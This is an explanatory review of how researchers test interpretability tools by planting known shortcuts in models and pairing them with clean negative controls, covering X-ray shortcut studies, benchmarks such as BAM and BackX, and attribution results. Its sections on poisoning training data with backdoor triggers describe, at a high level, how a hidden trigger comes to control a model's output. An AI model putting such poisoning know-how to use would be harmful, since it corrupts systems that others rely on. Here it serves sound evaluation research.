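# Planted Shortcuts and Negative Controls for Testing Interpretability Tools

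## Why interpretability tools need tests with a known answer

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a trained neural network bases its outputs on. Engineers use them to check image classifiers, and safety researchers use them to look for things in language models that the models' answers do not reveal. The tools also need checking, but for an ordinary model nobody knows the right answer to compare their output with. One solution is for researchers to train a model to rely on a feature they chose, then check whether the tool finds it. They also run the tool on a model where there is nothing to find.

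*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts with an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. Suppose she runs a tool that highlights the parts of the image that mattered to the network. If it highlights the knee joint, the model may be sound, or the tool may have missed the tag. If it highlights the tag, the model may depend on it, or the tool may highlight any patch of sharp-edged text. Looking at more of these pictures would not settle either question. She needs the tool's track record on models where somebody already knew about the tag.

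### Shortcuts in real models

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding whether a feature is a shortcut takes knowledge of the subject, such as the medical knowledge needed to say that a hospital tag is unrelated to a patient's bones.

The closest real case to the engineer's comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a model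 ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. When they picked training patients so that pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score on those hospitals rose to 0.899 and its score in Indiana fell to 0.641. This is close to planting a shortcut, since the researchers controlled how well the hospital predicted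 pneumonia.

Hip fractures are the other standard example, and people often describe it wrongly. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then built test sets that matched patients with and without fractures on other variables. Matching on age and sex barely changed the score (0.76). Matching on further patient traits, such as pain and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, lowered it to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

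Adebayo and colleagues cite the study by Badgeley and colleagues as an example of a model that relied on scanner type. In that study, the perfect score was for recognising the scanner from the image, but *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner as predicting fracture labels with perfect accuracy. Badgeley and colleagues balanced the scanner together with all the other variables, so it is not known how much the scanner alone contributed to the drop in performance.

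Newer models have the same problem. Networks trained to detect a collapsed lung often rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and large pretrained image encoders do not solve this, according to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026). *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays, and found that current models raised their predictions for other diseases as well. Some of these increases are probably justified, because the generator often also enlarged the heart without being asked to.

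None of these cases can be used to test an interpretability tool, because the correct answer is only partly known. The hip-fracture study implicates a group of variables rather than a single one. In the pneumonia study, the metal token looks like the shortcut, yet about 36 of the 49 regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Even the records of which images contain a shortcut can be wrong. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected five standout images by eye and found drains in three that the dataset's automatic labels listed as drain-free.

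### What goes into each tool and what comes out

**Attribution methods** take a model, one input and one output, such as the score F for "arthritis". They return a number for every pixel, which people usually view as a heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, give the formulas for the common ones:

- The input gradient, |∇F(x)|, measures how much the score moves when a pixel changes slightly. One variant multiplies the result by the pixel's own value.
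- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image N times and averages the gradients, (1/N) Σ ∇F(x + nᵢ), which removes some of the speckle.
- Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x₀, often plain black, and adds up the gradients along the path to the real one: (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα.
- Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself, discarding negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

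A heatmap can mark a location, but it cannot show that the whole image is too bright. It also cannot show which property of the highlighted object matters, a limit that Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) stress in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*.

**Concept activation methods** start with a concept the user names and images that show it to different degrees. A simple linear model learns which direction in the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce) corresponds to the concept. The tool measures how much the output changes when the activations move a little in that direction, and returns one sensitivity score per concept. The engineer would have to think of "hospital tag" herself. Janizek and colleagues loosen this requirement by using a second model to label the images, so they can screen a list built on the 20,000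 most common English words.

**Influence functions** trace a prediction back to the training data. Given a test image, they rank the training examples by their estimated effect on the model's error for that image. If the arthritis model relies on the tag, tagged X-rays should be concentrated near the top of the ranking.

**Probes** are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The user supplies the activations and the property of interest for each input, and the probe's accuracy measures how well it recovers that property. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of an X-ray model called MedCLIP to see where confidence in a diagnosis built up. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point about scanner and hospital information.

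**Sparse autoencoders** don't require researchers to name a property in advance. They rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In one set-up from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the set is eight times as large as the layer, 32 features are active at a time, and the rewritten version keeps 93 to 99% of the variation in the original. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. These names are guesses, and Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that many features may be illusory or play no causal part in the output.

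### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Barez and colleagues also say that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility, assuming that a method works because its result looks right. This habit conflates two qualities that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will act on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the fluent explanations language models write for their own answers can hide a reliance on spurious correlations.

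In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with 10% of the training labels flipped. For pictures with flipped labels, they compared the heatmap from this network, which had learned the wrong label, with the heatmap from a network that had learned the right one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried. Someone reassured by the sound network's heatmap would probably have been reassured by the faulty network's too.

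Users can also be misled when they already suspect a shortcut. A radiologist who has read about models relying on hospital tags will tend to believe a heatmap that highlights one, but the heatmap would look the same if the tool highlighted text regardless of what the model used. The match with the radiologist's suspicion makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is correct.

### The two-by-two design

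Researchers can test whether a tool's output changes when the correct answer changes. They train some models to rely on a planted shortcut, a feature they add to the training data themselves, and train others without it. To confirm which models rely on the shortcut, they add the feature to images and count how often the prediction changes. Then they run the tool on both kinds of model. Each run has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model relies on the shortcut and whether the tool reports that it does.

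| | Tool reports the shortcut | Tool does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the shortcut** (positive control) | Detection | Miss |
| **Clean model** (negative control) | False alarm | Correct silence |

A positive control is a test case in which the effect is known to be present, so a sound tool should report it. A negative control is one in which the effect is known to be absent but the usual sources of error remain, so a sound tool should report nothing. The detection rate is the share of models with the planted defect in which the tool finds it. The false-alarm rate is the share of models without the defect in which the tool reports it.

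Other fields use different names for the same two numbers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* calls them the positive and null acceptance rates. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which compares statistical methods for auditing language models, uses the term "recall" when something has been planted and counts every flag as a false positive when nothing has been planted.

In an invented example, a tool is tested on 20 tagged models and 20 clean ones. It reports the tag in 18 of the tagged models and 12 of the clean ones, so its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 60%. The detection rate looks good on its own, but the tool is only one and a half times as likely to report the tag in a tagged model as in a clean one, and an engineer using the tool should care about that ratio. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that how far a result supports a claim depends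 on how often the result would appear if the claim were true and how often it would appear if the claim were false.

A tool that reports the tag for every model gets a perfect score if it is tested only on positive controls. When Cajas and colleagues ran a set of shortcut detectors on synthetic data containing no shortcut, three detectors flagged one every time. In their tests on real X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods had indicated that the models' internal representations carried a patient's sex. Without those three detectors, the count is three to five out of ten.

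Tests in physics can have a similar problem. One test of a simplified model of a physical system is whether the model can predict its own future states. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies this test to a model that maps every state to zero. Because its state is always zero, the model predicts its own future perfectly, and it passes on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

A tool can also fail in the opposite way, by never reporting anything. Its false-alarm rate would be zero, so it would look excellent if tested only on clean models. A negative result therefore needs to be backed by a positive control, which shows that the tool can detect an effect known to be present. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding patterns in genetic sequences, includes both negative and positive controls, and treats an empty result as informative only if the same analysis recovers a planted effect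 of comparable size.

A negative control has to include whatever might mislead the method being tested. If the engineer tested the tool on a clean model and an X-ray with no tag, the result would prove little, since there would be no tag to report. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) therefore give their clean models images that do carry the tag. Epidemiologists follow the same principle when they choose negative controls.

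Janizek and colleagues describe how a correlation left in the test images can change what an interpretability tool reports. In their example, a model has learned to detect pneumonia from the lungs and ignores the marker in the corner of the image. A user tests it on images from a hospital where the marker and pneumonia happen to occur together. A tool that only looks for correlations between image features and predictions will report the marker, even though removing it would not change the model's predictions.

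They tested a version of this with 60 models trained on simple coloured shapes. One feature was negatively correlated with the label in the training images but positively correlated with it in the test images. A correlational tool got the direction of that feature's effect right 18% of the time, compared with 92% for their own method, which uses the model's activations and gradients. Both approaches worked well in their earlier trials, where the test images matched the training data.

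## How a shortcut is planted and the model's reliance on it confirmed

The two-by-two design only works if researchers know which models rely on the shortcut. Adding a feature to the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on it, because something else may be easier for the network to use.

### From pasted tag to confirmed reliance

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. They built their defective models in four steps.

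1. They chose a feature: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. Each occupies a definite part of the image, so researchers know where a correct heatmap should point.
2. They tied the feature to one class with a contamination function. This function takes an image, its label and the feature, and returns the image to train on. For the tag, it pastes "MGH" onto every pre-puberty X-ray and leaves the others alone.
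3. They trained a network on the result in the ordinary way. Nothing instructs the network to use the tag, but using it lowers the training error. They trained five models per condition, each from a different random start.
4. They added the tag to images that lacked it and counted how many predictions changed.

The count in step 4 gives the spurious score. Write f(x) for the class that the model predicts for image x, c for the feature, x + c for the same image with the feature added, and j for the class tied to the feature. Then:

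spurious score = P( f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

The score is the share of images that the model moves into class j when the feature is added, among those it did not already put there. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. Their normal models are the clean models of the two-by-two design.

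As an invented example, suppose a model classifies 200 untagged X-rays and puts 40 of them in the pre-puberty class. The researchers set those 40 aside and add the tag to the other 160. If 148 of them move to pre-puberty, the score is 148/160 = 0.925, and the model counts as spurious. If only 6 of the 160 move for a model trained without the tag, its score is 0.04. That is low enough, but with three features and five classes, the model's other 14 scores must also be low. A model that scored 0.5 would belong to neither group.

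If the researchers had counted the 40 images they set aside as successes for the tag, the model trained without the tag would have scored 46/200 = 0.23 and failed the test for a clean model.

A high spurious score shows that the tag is enough to change the prediction. The model could still use the bones as well, with the tag outweighing them when the two conflict. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. This comparison assumes that the model ignores the bones, which a high spurious score doesn't show.

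The score is also an average, so a model can pass at 0.9 while the tag fails to switch the prediction for one image in ten. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which plants shortcuts in classifiers that take an image and text, addresses this by keeping only the test inputs where the prediction follows the shortcut despite contradictory evidence. This confirms reliance on each input kept, but it leaves out the cases where the shortcut and the real evidence agree, which are the usual ones when a shortcut works.

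### Pasting objects onto scenes

A shortcut can be enough to change a model's prediction without being the only feature that matters, and this was a problem for an earlier dataset. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in their training images on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network classified pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, which they took as proof that it had learned the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it could be highly accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together, so a heatmap that highlights the dog is not necessarily wrong.

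*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) argues that although nobody knows exactly how important a feature is to a model, researchers can arrange for it to matter more to one model than to another. Its dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten kinds of object pasted at a random place in one of ten kinds of scene. Every combination has 1,000 images, so the object gives no clue to the scene. Yang and Kim used the same images to train one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed the object and the scene in turn.

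| | Whole image | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network that names the object** | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| **Network that names the scene** | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten classes would give about 10% accuracy, so each network does no better than guessing without the part of the image it was trained to classify, and slightly better without the other part. A sound tool should therefore give a pasted dog a higher score in the object network than in the scene network, but BAM doesn't specify how high either score should be.

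Zhou and colleagues object that a network might fail on some of these test images because they look like nothing in the training data. This objection is reasonable for the images with grey backgrounds, although the object network did well on them. It is weaker for the images without the object, because they are ordinary photographs of scenes.

### Reassigning the labels

To guarantee that a model uses the planted feature, Zhou and colleagues made everything else in the image less predictive of the label. They took photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A model that uses only the bird has an expected accuracy of at most p* = max(r, 1 − r). They then added a mark, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive. Any model with an expected accuracy above p* must be using the mark.

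At r = 0.5 the labels are random and nothing in the original photograph predicts them, so a model with near-perfect accuracy must rely almost entirely on the watermark. This is a stronger guarantee than pasting tags or objects can give.

A model could still beat p* on a particular test set by luck. For N test images and a measured accuracy of p, the probability of that is at most

Σ C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = ⌊pN⌋ to N.

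Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each pair of species. The chance of reaching 95% accuracy without the watermark is about 10⁻⁴⁴ at r = 0.5 and about 0.8% at r = 0.9, so milder reassignment requires a larger test set.

When r is above 0.5, the model can also use the bird, so the correct share of credit for the altered part of the image is a range. Zhou and colleagues calculate this range with the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit among contributors. For a near-perfect model, the altered part should receive at least 1.5 − r of the credit. This minimum is 100% at r = 0.5, 60% at r = 0.9, and 50% at r = 1, where every label is genuine. At r = 1, a tool that gives the watermark 55% of the credit and one that gives it 95% are both acceptable.

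We can be most certain that a model relies on the planted shortcut when the model is least realistic. If labels are assigned by coin flip, the network can't predict them by recognizing birds, so the shortcut is all it has to learn. The pneumonia networks trained by Zech and colleagues were harder to interpret because they probably combined real signs of disease with clues about the hospital.

### Inserting tokens into text

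With text classifiers, researchers can plant a shortcut while keeping the real task and most of the guarantee that the model relies on the shortcut. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They copied a random example, inserted invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data, and set the label according to those tokens, regardless of the text's content. They repeated this until each dataset was 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In the others, a token determines the label only if a particular second token is also present, or the order of two tokens determines it.

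This setup applies label reassignment at r = 0.5 to only the added examples. Two tests on examples that all contained the tokens confirmed that the models relied on them. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which shows that the tokens were the only useful evidence for predicting these labels. On ordinary text, the models trained on the mixed data lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so they had still learned the real task.

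Invented tokens may be easier for a tool to pick out than real words, so Zhou and colleagues planted their text shortcut in common words instead. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. In a harder version, the articles in one half of the review follow the label, while those in the other half are all set to one article chosen at random. A tool that highlights articles in general will also highlight the uninformative ones, and the researchers will know that it is wrong.

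### Poisoning a model with a trigger

Security researchers have long studied backdoor attacks, in which an attacker alters the training data so that a hidden pattern, the trigger, controls a model's output. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used such attacks to test interpretability tools in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They retrained a working image classifier on data in which some images carried a trigger and a false label. The retrained model classifies clean images as before, but assigns images with the trigger to the class the attacker chose.

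Yang and colleagues confirmed the model's reliance on the trigger by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. The spurious score is almost the same, but it excludes images that the model already assigns to the target class rather than images whose true label is the target class. They achieved attack success rates of up to 100%.

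The false labels in poisoned data make the trigger contradict the rest of the image, so the model has to learn to follow the trigger. When Adebayo and colleagues pasted tags onto pre-puberty X-rays, the tag and the bones indicated the same label in every training image, so the training data did not determine which the model would follow if they conflicted.

The clean and poisoned versions of an image differ only in the trigger, so the trigger caused the change in the output, but the rest of the image may also affect the output. For example, a poisoned picture of a cat still contains a cat, which may add to the model's score for "cat". Yang and colleagues therefore score tools on changes in the output and subtract what the rest of the image contributes.

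### How the construction can fail

Networks don't always learn the planted feature. When Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models on coin-flip labels, 70% passed 95% accuracy. The researchers excluded the rest, which had learned the mark imperfectly or not at all. They warn that a network may not learn a feature that looks obvious to a person. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) first measured how the intensity of each planted mark affected a model's reliance on it, then chose settings that maximised reliance. They trained 100 models with each mark and 100 without, which makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual network.

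Sometimes the network relies on a different part of the image than the researcher expects. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network can identify the negative images by the absence of a watermark along the top edge. A heatmap that highlights the empty top edge would then be correct, but a researcher expecting it to highlight the bottom watermark would count it as an error. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by treating all the areas where a mark could appear as a single region and giving a tool credit for highlighting anything inside it.

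Cutting and pasting can also leave clues. In the 2020 dataset of birds and dogs, a dog-shaped hole in the background still shows that the missing object is a dog. So when a heatmap outlines the dog, the network may be using the edge of the background. Yang and colleagues make a similar complaint about CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. Its objects cast shadows, so the evidence for an object extends beyond the area the benchmark counts as correct.

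The editing itself can become a clue if researchers edit only one class. If they paste tags only onto pre-puberty X-rays, any trace of the pasting predicts pre-puberty as well as the tag does. Bastings and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem in their two-token rules for text. They also put one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so an unusual token alone did not mark an example as artificial. In BAM, every training image contains a pasted object, so pasting cannot distinguish one class from another.

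A final problem arises when the check works the same way as the tool. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) test a method that hides part of an image and measures how the output changes. Their main reference answers also came from hiding parts of images. They acknowledge that this might inflate the agreement between the method and the reference answers, and they ran another experiment to address this.

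### Checking a dataset for unwanted shortcuts

Researchers discovered most of these failures after the datasets were published. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tried to rule them out beforehand in *GridVQA-X*. Their models answer questions about a grid of coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. The shortcut is to count all the red squares and ignore where they are.

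The experiment uses two datasets. In the shortcut dataset, no red square ever appears where it should not count, so a model trained on it can always get the right answer by counting them all, without using position. In the clean dataset, the generator adds red squares where they should not count, so a model trained on it has to use position.

Belsare and colleagues looked for other shortcuts by asking which parts of the problem a model could ignore: the image, the question, the positions, or one of several position conditions. They turned each possibility into a simple rule and measured how often the rule gave the right answer.

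| Rule | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 37.2% for one type of counting question |
| Count all matching objects, ignoring position | 36.07% in the clean dataset, 100% in the shortcut dataset |
| Go by the most common kind of object | About 44% on average, where the generator balanced the objects deliberately |
| Ignore one of two position conditions | 16.4% or 16.87%, depending on which one |

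Several of these rules still work more than a third of the time. That is acceptable because the model trained on clean data was right every time on all 19 types of question in the sparser grids, which no rule in the table could do. As with label reassignment, a model that beats the best score possible from a cue alone must be using something else.

Belsare and colleagues then tested the shortcut model on the clean dataset. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 49%, and to 8% on one type of counting question with two position conditions. Its accuracy stayed at 100% on questions that don't mention position, so the model could still recognise colours and shapes. The common answers appear almost equally often in both datasets, so a change in answer frequencies cannot explain the drop. These results show that the model doesn't handle position properly. A more direct test would check whether its wrong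 answers equal the total number of matching objects, as they would if it used the shortcut.

The search covers only shortcuts that involve colour, shape, position or the frequency of answers, so it would miss a flaw in how the computer draws the shapes. Removing one shortcut also created a new regularity. Because the image contains so many extra red squares, the colour in the question is nearly always the most common one (99.36% of cases for one type of question). This doesn't reveal the count, but a model could learn from the image alone which colour to count. A tool that assigned little importance to the word "red" might then be right, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

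### Varying strength and visibility

A tool that finds a perfect shortcut may miss a weaker one, and real shortcuts are often imperfect. In the pneumonia study, the hospital was a strong clue but far from certain. Training models with shortcuts of several strengths shows how much a model must rely on a shortcut before a tool detects it, and whether the tool's output rises with reliance. Zhou and colleagues trained 120 models this way, with r between 0.5 and 1. Researchers who plant behaviours in language models also need to match the strength of what they plant to what occurs naturally.

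The strength of the correlation in the data is only a rough guide to how much the model relies on it. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten, which made the dog steadily less informative. Bamboo forest was always among the classes with a dog, and they measured how much accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed it. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when six or fewer classes had dogs, but never by more than 2 points when seven or more did. The model's reliance on the dog thus nearly disappeared in one step. Researchers should therefore compare a tool's output with the measured reliance at each setting, because even the output of a tool that tracked this model perfectly would look erratic when plotted against the number of classes with dogs.

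Tests should also vary how visible the mark is. People can often spot a large watermark without a tool, so the tool is most useful for marks they would overlook. Zhou and colleagues used five levels of visibility for each kind of mark, such as watermark text from 7 to 15 pixels high and random noise in 2% to 10% of the pixels in a stripe. They kept the region that counted as correct the same size throughout. If it had grown with the mark, more of the heatmap would have fallen inside it by chance. Yang and colleagues blended their visible trigger into the image at adjustable opacity, and also used triggers that people cannot see.

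A fainter mark can be harder both for the network to learn and for the tool to find, so researchers need to measure the network's reliance on the mark at every level of visibility. Otherwise they may blame a tool for missing a mark that the network barely used.

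## What attribution methods show when the planted feature is known

Once researchers know where the planted feature is and that the model relies on it, they can check whether a heatmap highlights it. They also have to work out what a useless heatmap would score, because one that spreads credit over the image at random still puts some of it on the planted feature, and more if the feature is large.

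### How much credit lands on the mark

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of a heatmap's credit that falls in the region where the mark can appear. If sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, then

share = (Σ |sᵢ| over the region) / (Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image)

A random heatmap would score about 40% for a region that covers 40% of the image. For the models trained on coin-flip labels, a correct heatmap should score close to 100% whatever the region's size.

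The models were ResNet-34 networks, a common type of image classifier, trained to tell apart similar bird species. Zhou and colleagues tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad and three methods that work differently:

- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer, weights each one by how strongly it affects the output, and stretches the combined map to the size of the image.
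- LIME hides different combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.
- SHAP estimates each pixel's Shapley value by comparing the image with a set of background images.

None of the five methods came consistently close to 100% on the 70 models that had learned their mark. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its credit in regions that covered 40% of the image. A pixel inside the region got about 3.3 times as much credit as a pixel outside it. The other 31% of the credit went to parts of the image that carried no information about the label. Some of that credit may be accurate, because the bird could slightly change the score behind the network's decision, even though high accuracy limits how often it can change the decision itself.

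SHAP's results depended heavily on the type of mark, such as a watermark, a dimmed centre or blurred edges. With watermarks, the methods often did better on images that had one than on images that didn't. The network had probably learned to answer "negative" unless it found a watermark, so its negative answers depended on the watermark being absent. LIME works by hiding parts of an image, which can remove a watermark but can't easily add one.

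Zhou and colleagues also tracked the heatmaps during training. As a network's accuracy rises above chance, it must be relying more on the mark, so the mark's share of the credit should rise too. That share rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. The results were similar when they made the original labels more informative, which allows the network to rely less on the mark. The credit SHAP gave the watermark fell as it should, but the credit it gave the other marks did not, even though SHAP is designed to approximate the Shapley values that define the acceptable range.

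They ran a similar test of attention weights in text classifiers. People sometimes read these weights as a measure of each word's importance. In the beer reviews where only the articles predicted the label, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. In one version of the harder test, the informative articles received 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones 12.6%.

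### Faint marks

In 100 models trained with marks of varying visibility, Zhou and colleagues found no method that reliably identified the faint marks. SHAP attributed more importance to watermarks as they became easier to see, but the other combinations of method and mark showed no consistent trend.

The backdoor benchmark by Yang and colleagues helps rule out the possibility that networks rely less on faint marks. On small photographs, a trigger blended in at 10% opacity switched the prediction 99.3% of the time, compared with 100% at 50% opacity and above. The attribution methods did not locate the trigger any better as it became more visible. Yang and colleagues suggest that an obvious trigger is so easy to learn that training doesn't need to tune the weights finely to it, which would leave less for a heatmap to pick up.

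### Backdoor triggers as the answer key

A backdoor trigger has a known position and a known effect, so researchers can check whether a heatmap highlights the right pixels. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted triggers in 36 networks of three types (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) trained on ImageNet photographs. Half of the networks had one target class and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the corner or at random. The other half had eight target classes, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture.

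Lin and colleagues drew a box around the most salient part of each heatmap and scored it in two main ways. The overlap is the area shared by the box and the trigger, divided by the total area that they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. The recovery rate is the share of images that the network classifies correctly again after the researchers restore the original pixels inside the box. They used 100 test images and seven methods. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records how the output changes, feature ablation blanks out fixed groups of pixels, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's map by that of guided backpropagation. Averaging their published figures over the 18 networks with a single target gives these results:

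| Method | Average overlap | Lowest and highest overlap | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.74 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.02 to 0.74 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.08 to 0.80 | 74% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.68 | 58% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.65 | 71% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.57 | 82% |

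Each method's scores vary more than the average scores differ between methods. Grad-CAM, for example, scored 0.74 for a large corner trigger on ResNet-50 and 0.02 for a small, randomly placed one on AlexNet. Occlusion and feature ablation did worse when the trigger's position was random, because they process the image in fixed steps or blocks and a trigger may straddle several of them.

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the whole trigger, but this depends on the recovery rate, which has no stated chance level and can be inflated by oversized boxes. In a standard 224 × 224 image, a box around the entire picture would have an overlap of only 0.07 with the largest trigger, yet it would get the highest possible recovery rate because it would restore the original image completely. LIME's results for differently shaped triggers in the corner look suspicious for this reason,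 since its recovery rate was 100% on all three types of network while its overlap was 0.17 or 0.18. The boxes either spread far beyond the trigger or covered just enough of it to disable it.

Yang and colleagues object that this benchmark doesn't ensure that the trigger alone causes the change in prediction. Their own benchmark, BackX, limits the highlighted area to the k% of pixels with the highest attribution. It replaces those pixels with pixels from the clean image and measures how often the attack still works. It also measures trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the top k%, which would be about k% for a random heatmap.

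Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on ResNets trained on ImageNet, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Integrated gradients and its relatives did best on traffic signs, while methods based on the plain gradient did best on CIFAR-10. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, a similar method. When the triggers were invisible and differed from image to image, even random heatmaps could undo the attack on ImageNet, so every method would have looked successful there without a random baseline. Yang and colleagues therefore left ImageNet out for these triggers.

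They also found that a method's score depends on choices that papers often leave unstated. Gradient-based methods did better when the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's attribution. These methods and the relatives of integrated gradients located triggers better when applied to the network's raw class score instead of the probability calculated from it. These settings alone could lead two studies to rank the same methods differently.

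### Comparing two models or two images

BAM, Yang and Kim's benchmark, scores differences between heatmaps because it has no ideal heatmap to compare them with. It mainly tests for false positives, meaning credit given to features that matter little. The networks were all ResNet-50s.

The **model contrast score** is the average attribution of the pasted object in the network that names objects, minus its average attribution in the network that names scenes. A good attribution method should have a large score. Over 10,000 images, TCAV, a concept activation method, scored highest, followed closely by Grad-CAM. These two also came closest to tracking the loss of accuracy across the series of networks in which the pasted dog varied in how informative it was. Guided backpropagation's attributions barely changed across the series and kept outlining the dog.

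The **input dependence rate** is the share of images in which the pasted object gets less credit than the piece of scenery it covers. It uses only the scene network. Yang and Kim expect the object to get less credit because removing it made the network more confident in 86.7% of correctly classified images. A random choice of pixels would give a rate of about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest rates, which means they had the fewest false positives.

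To measure the **input independence rate**, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed a network's output. In one example, the output changed by 0.2 compared with an overall size of 31.9, although the dog was still easy to see. They then checked whether adding the dog changed the attribution of that area by more than 10%. Apart from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, most methods attributed much more to the dog than to the scenery in over 80% of images. One of these methods, integrated gradients, multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, as does one variant of the plain gradient. A conspicuous object can therefore change the heatmap without changing the prediction.

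That figure may overstate the problem. A dog could leave the output unchanged because some of its pixels raise the score and others lower it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so they would count a sound method as wrong for highlighting the pixels that raise the score.

The plain gradient had few false positives on single networks but a low contrast score. A method that assigns little importance to pasted objects in every network would produce the same results.

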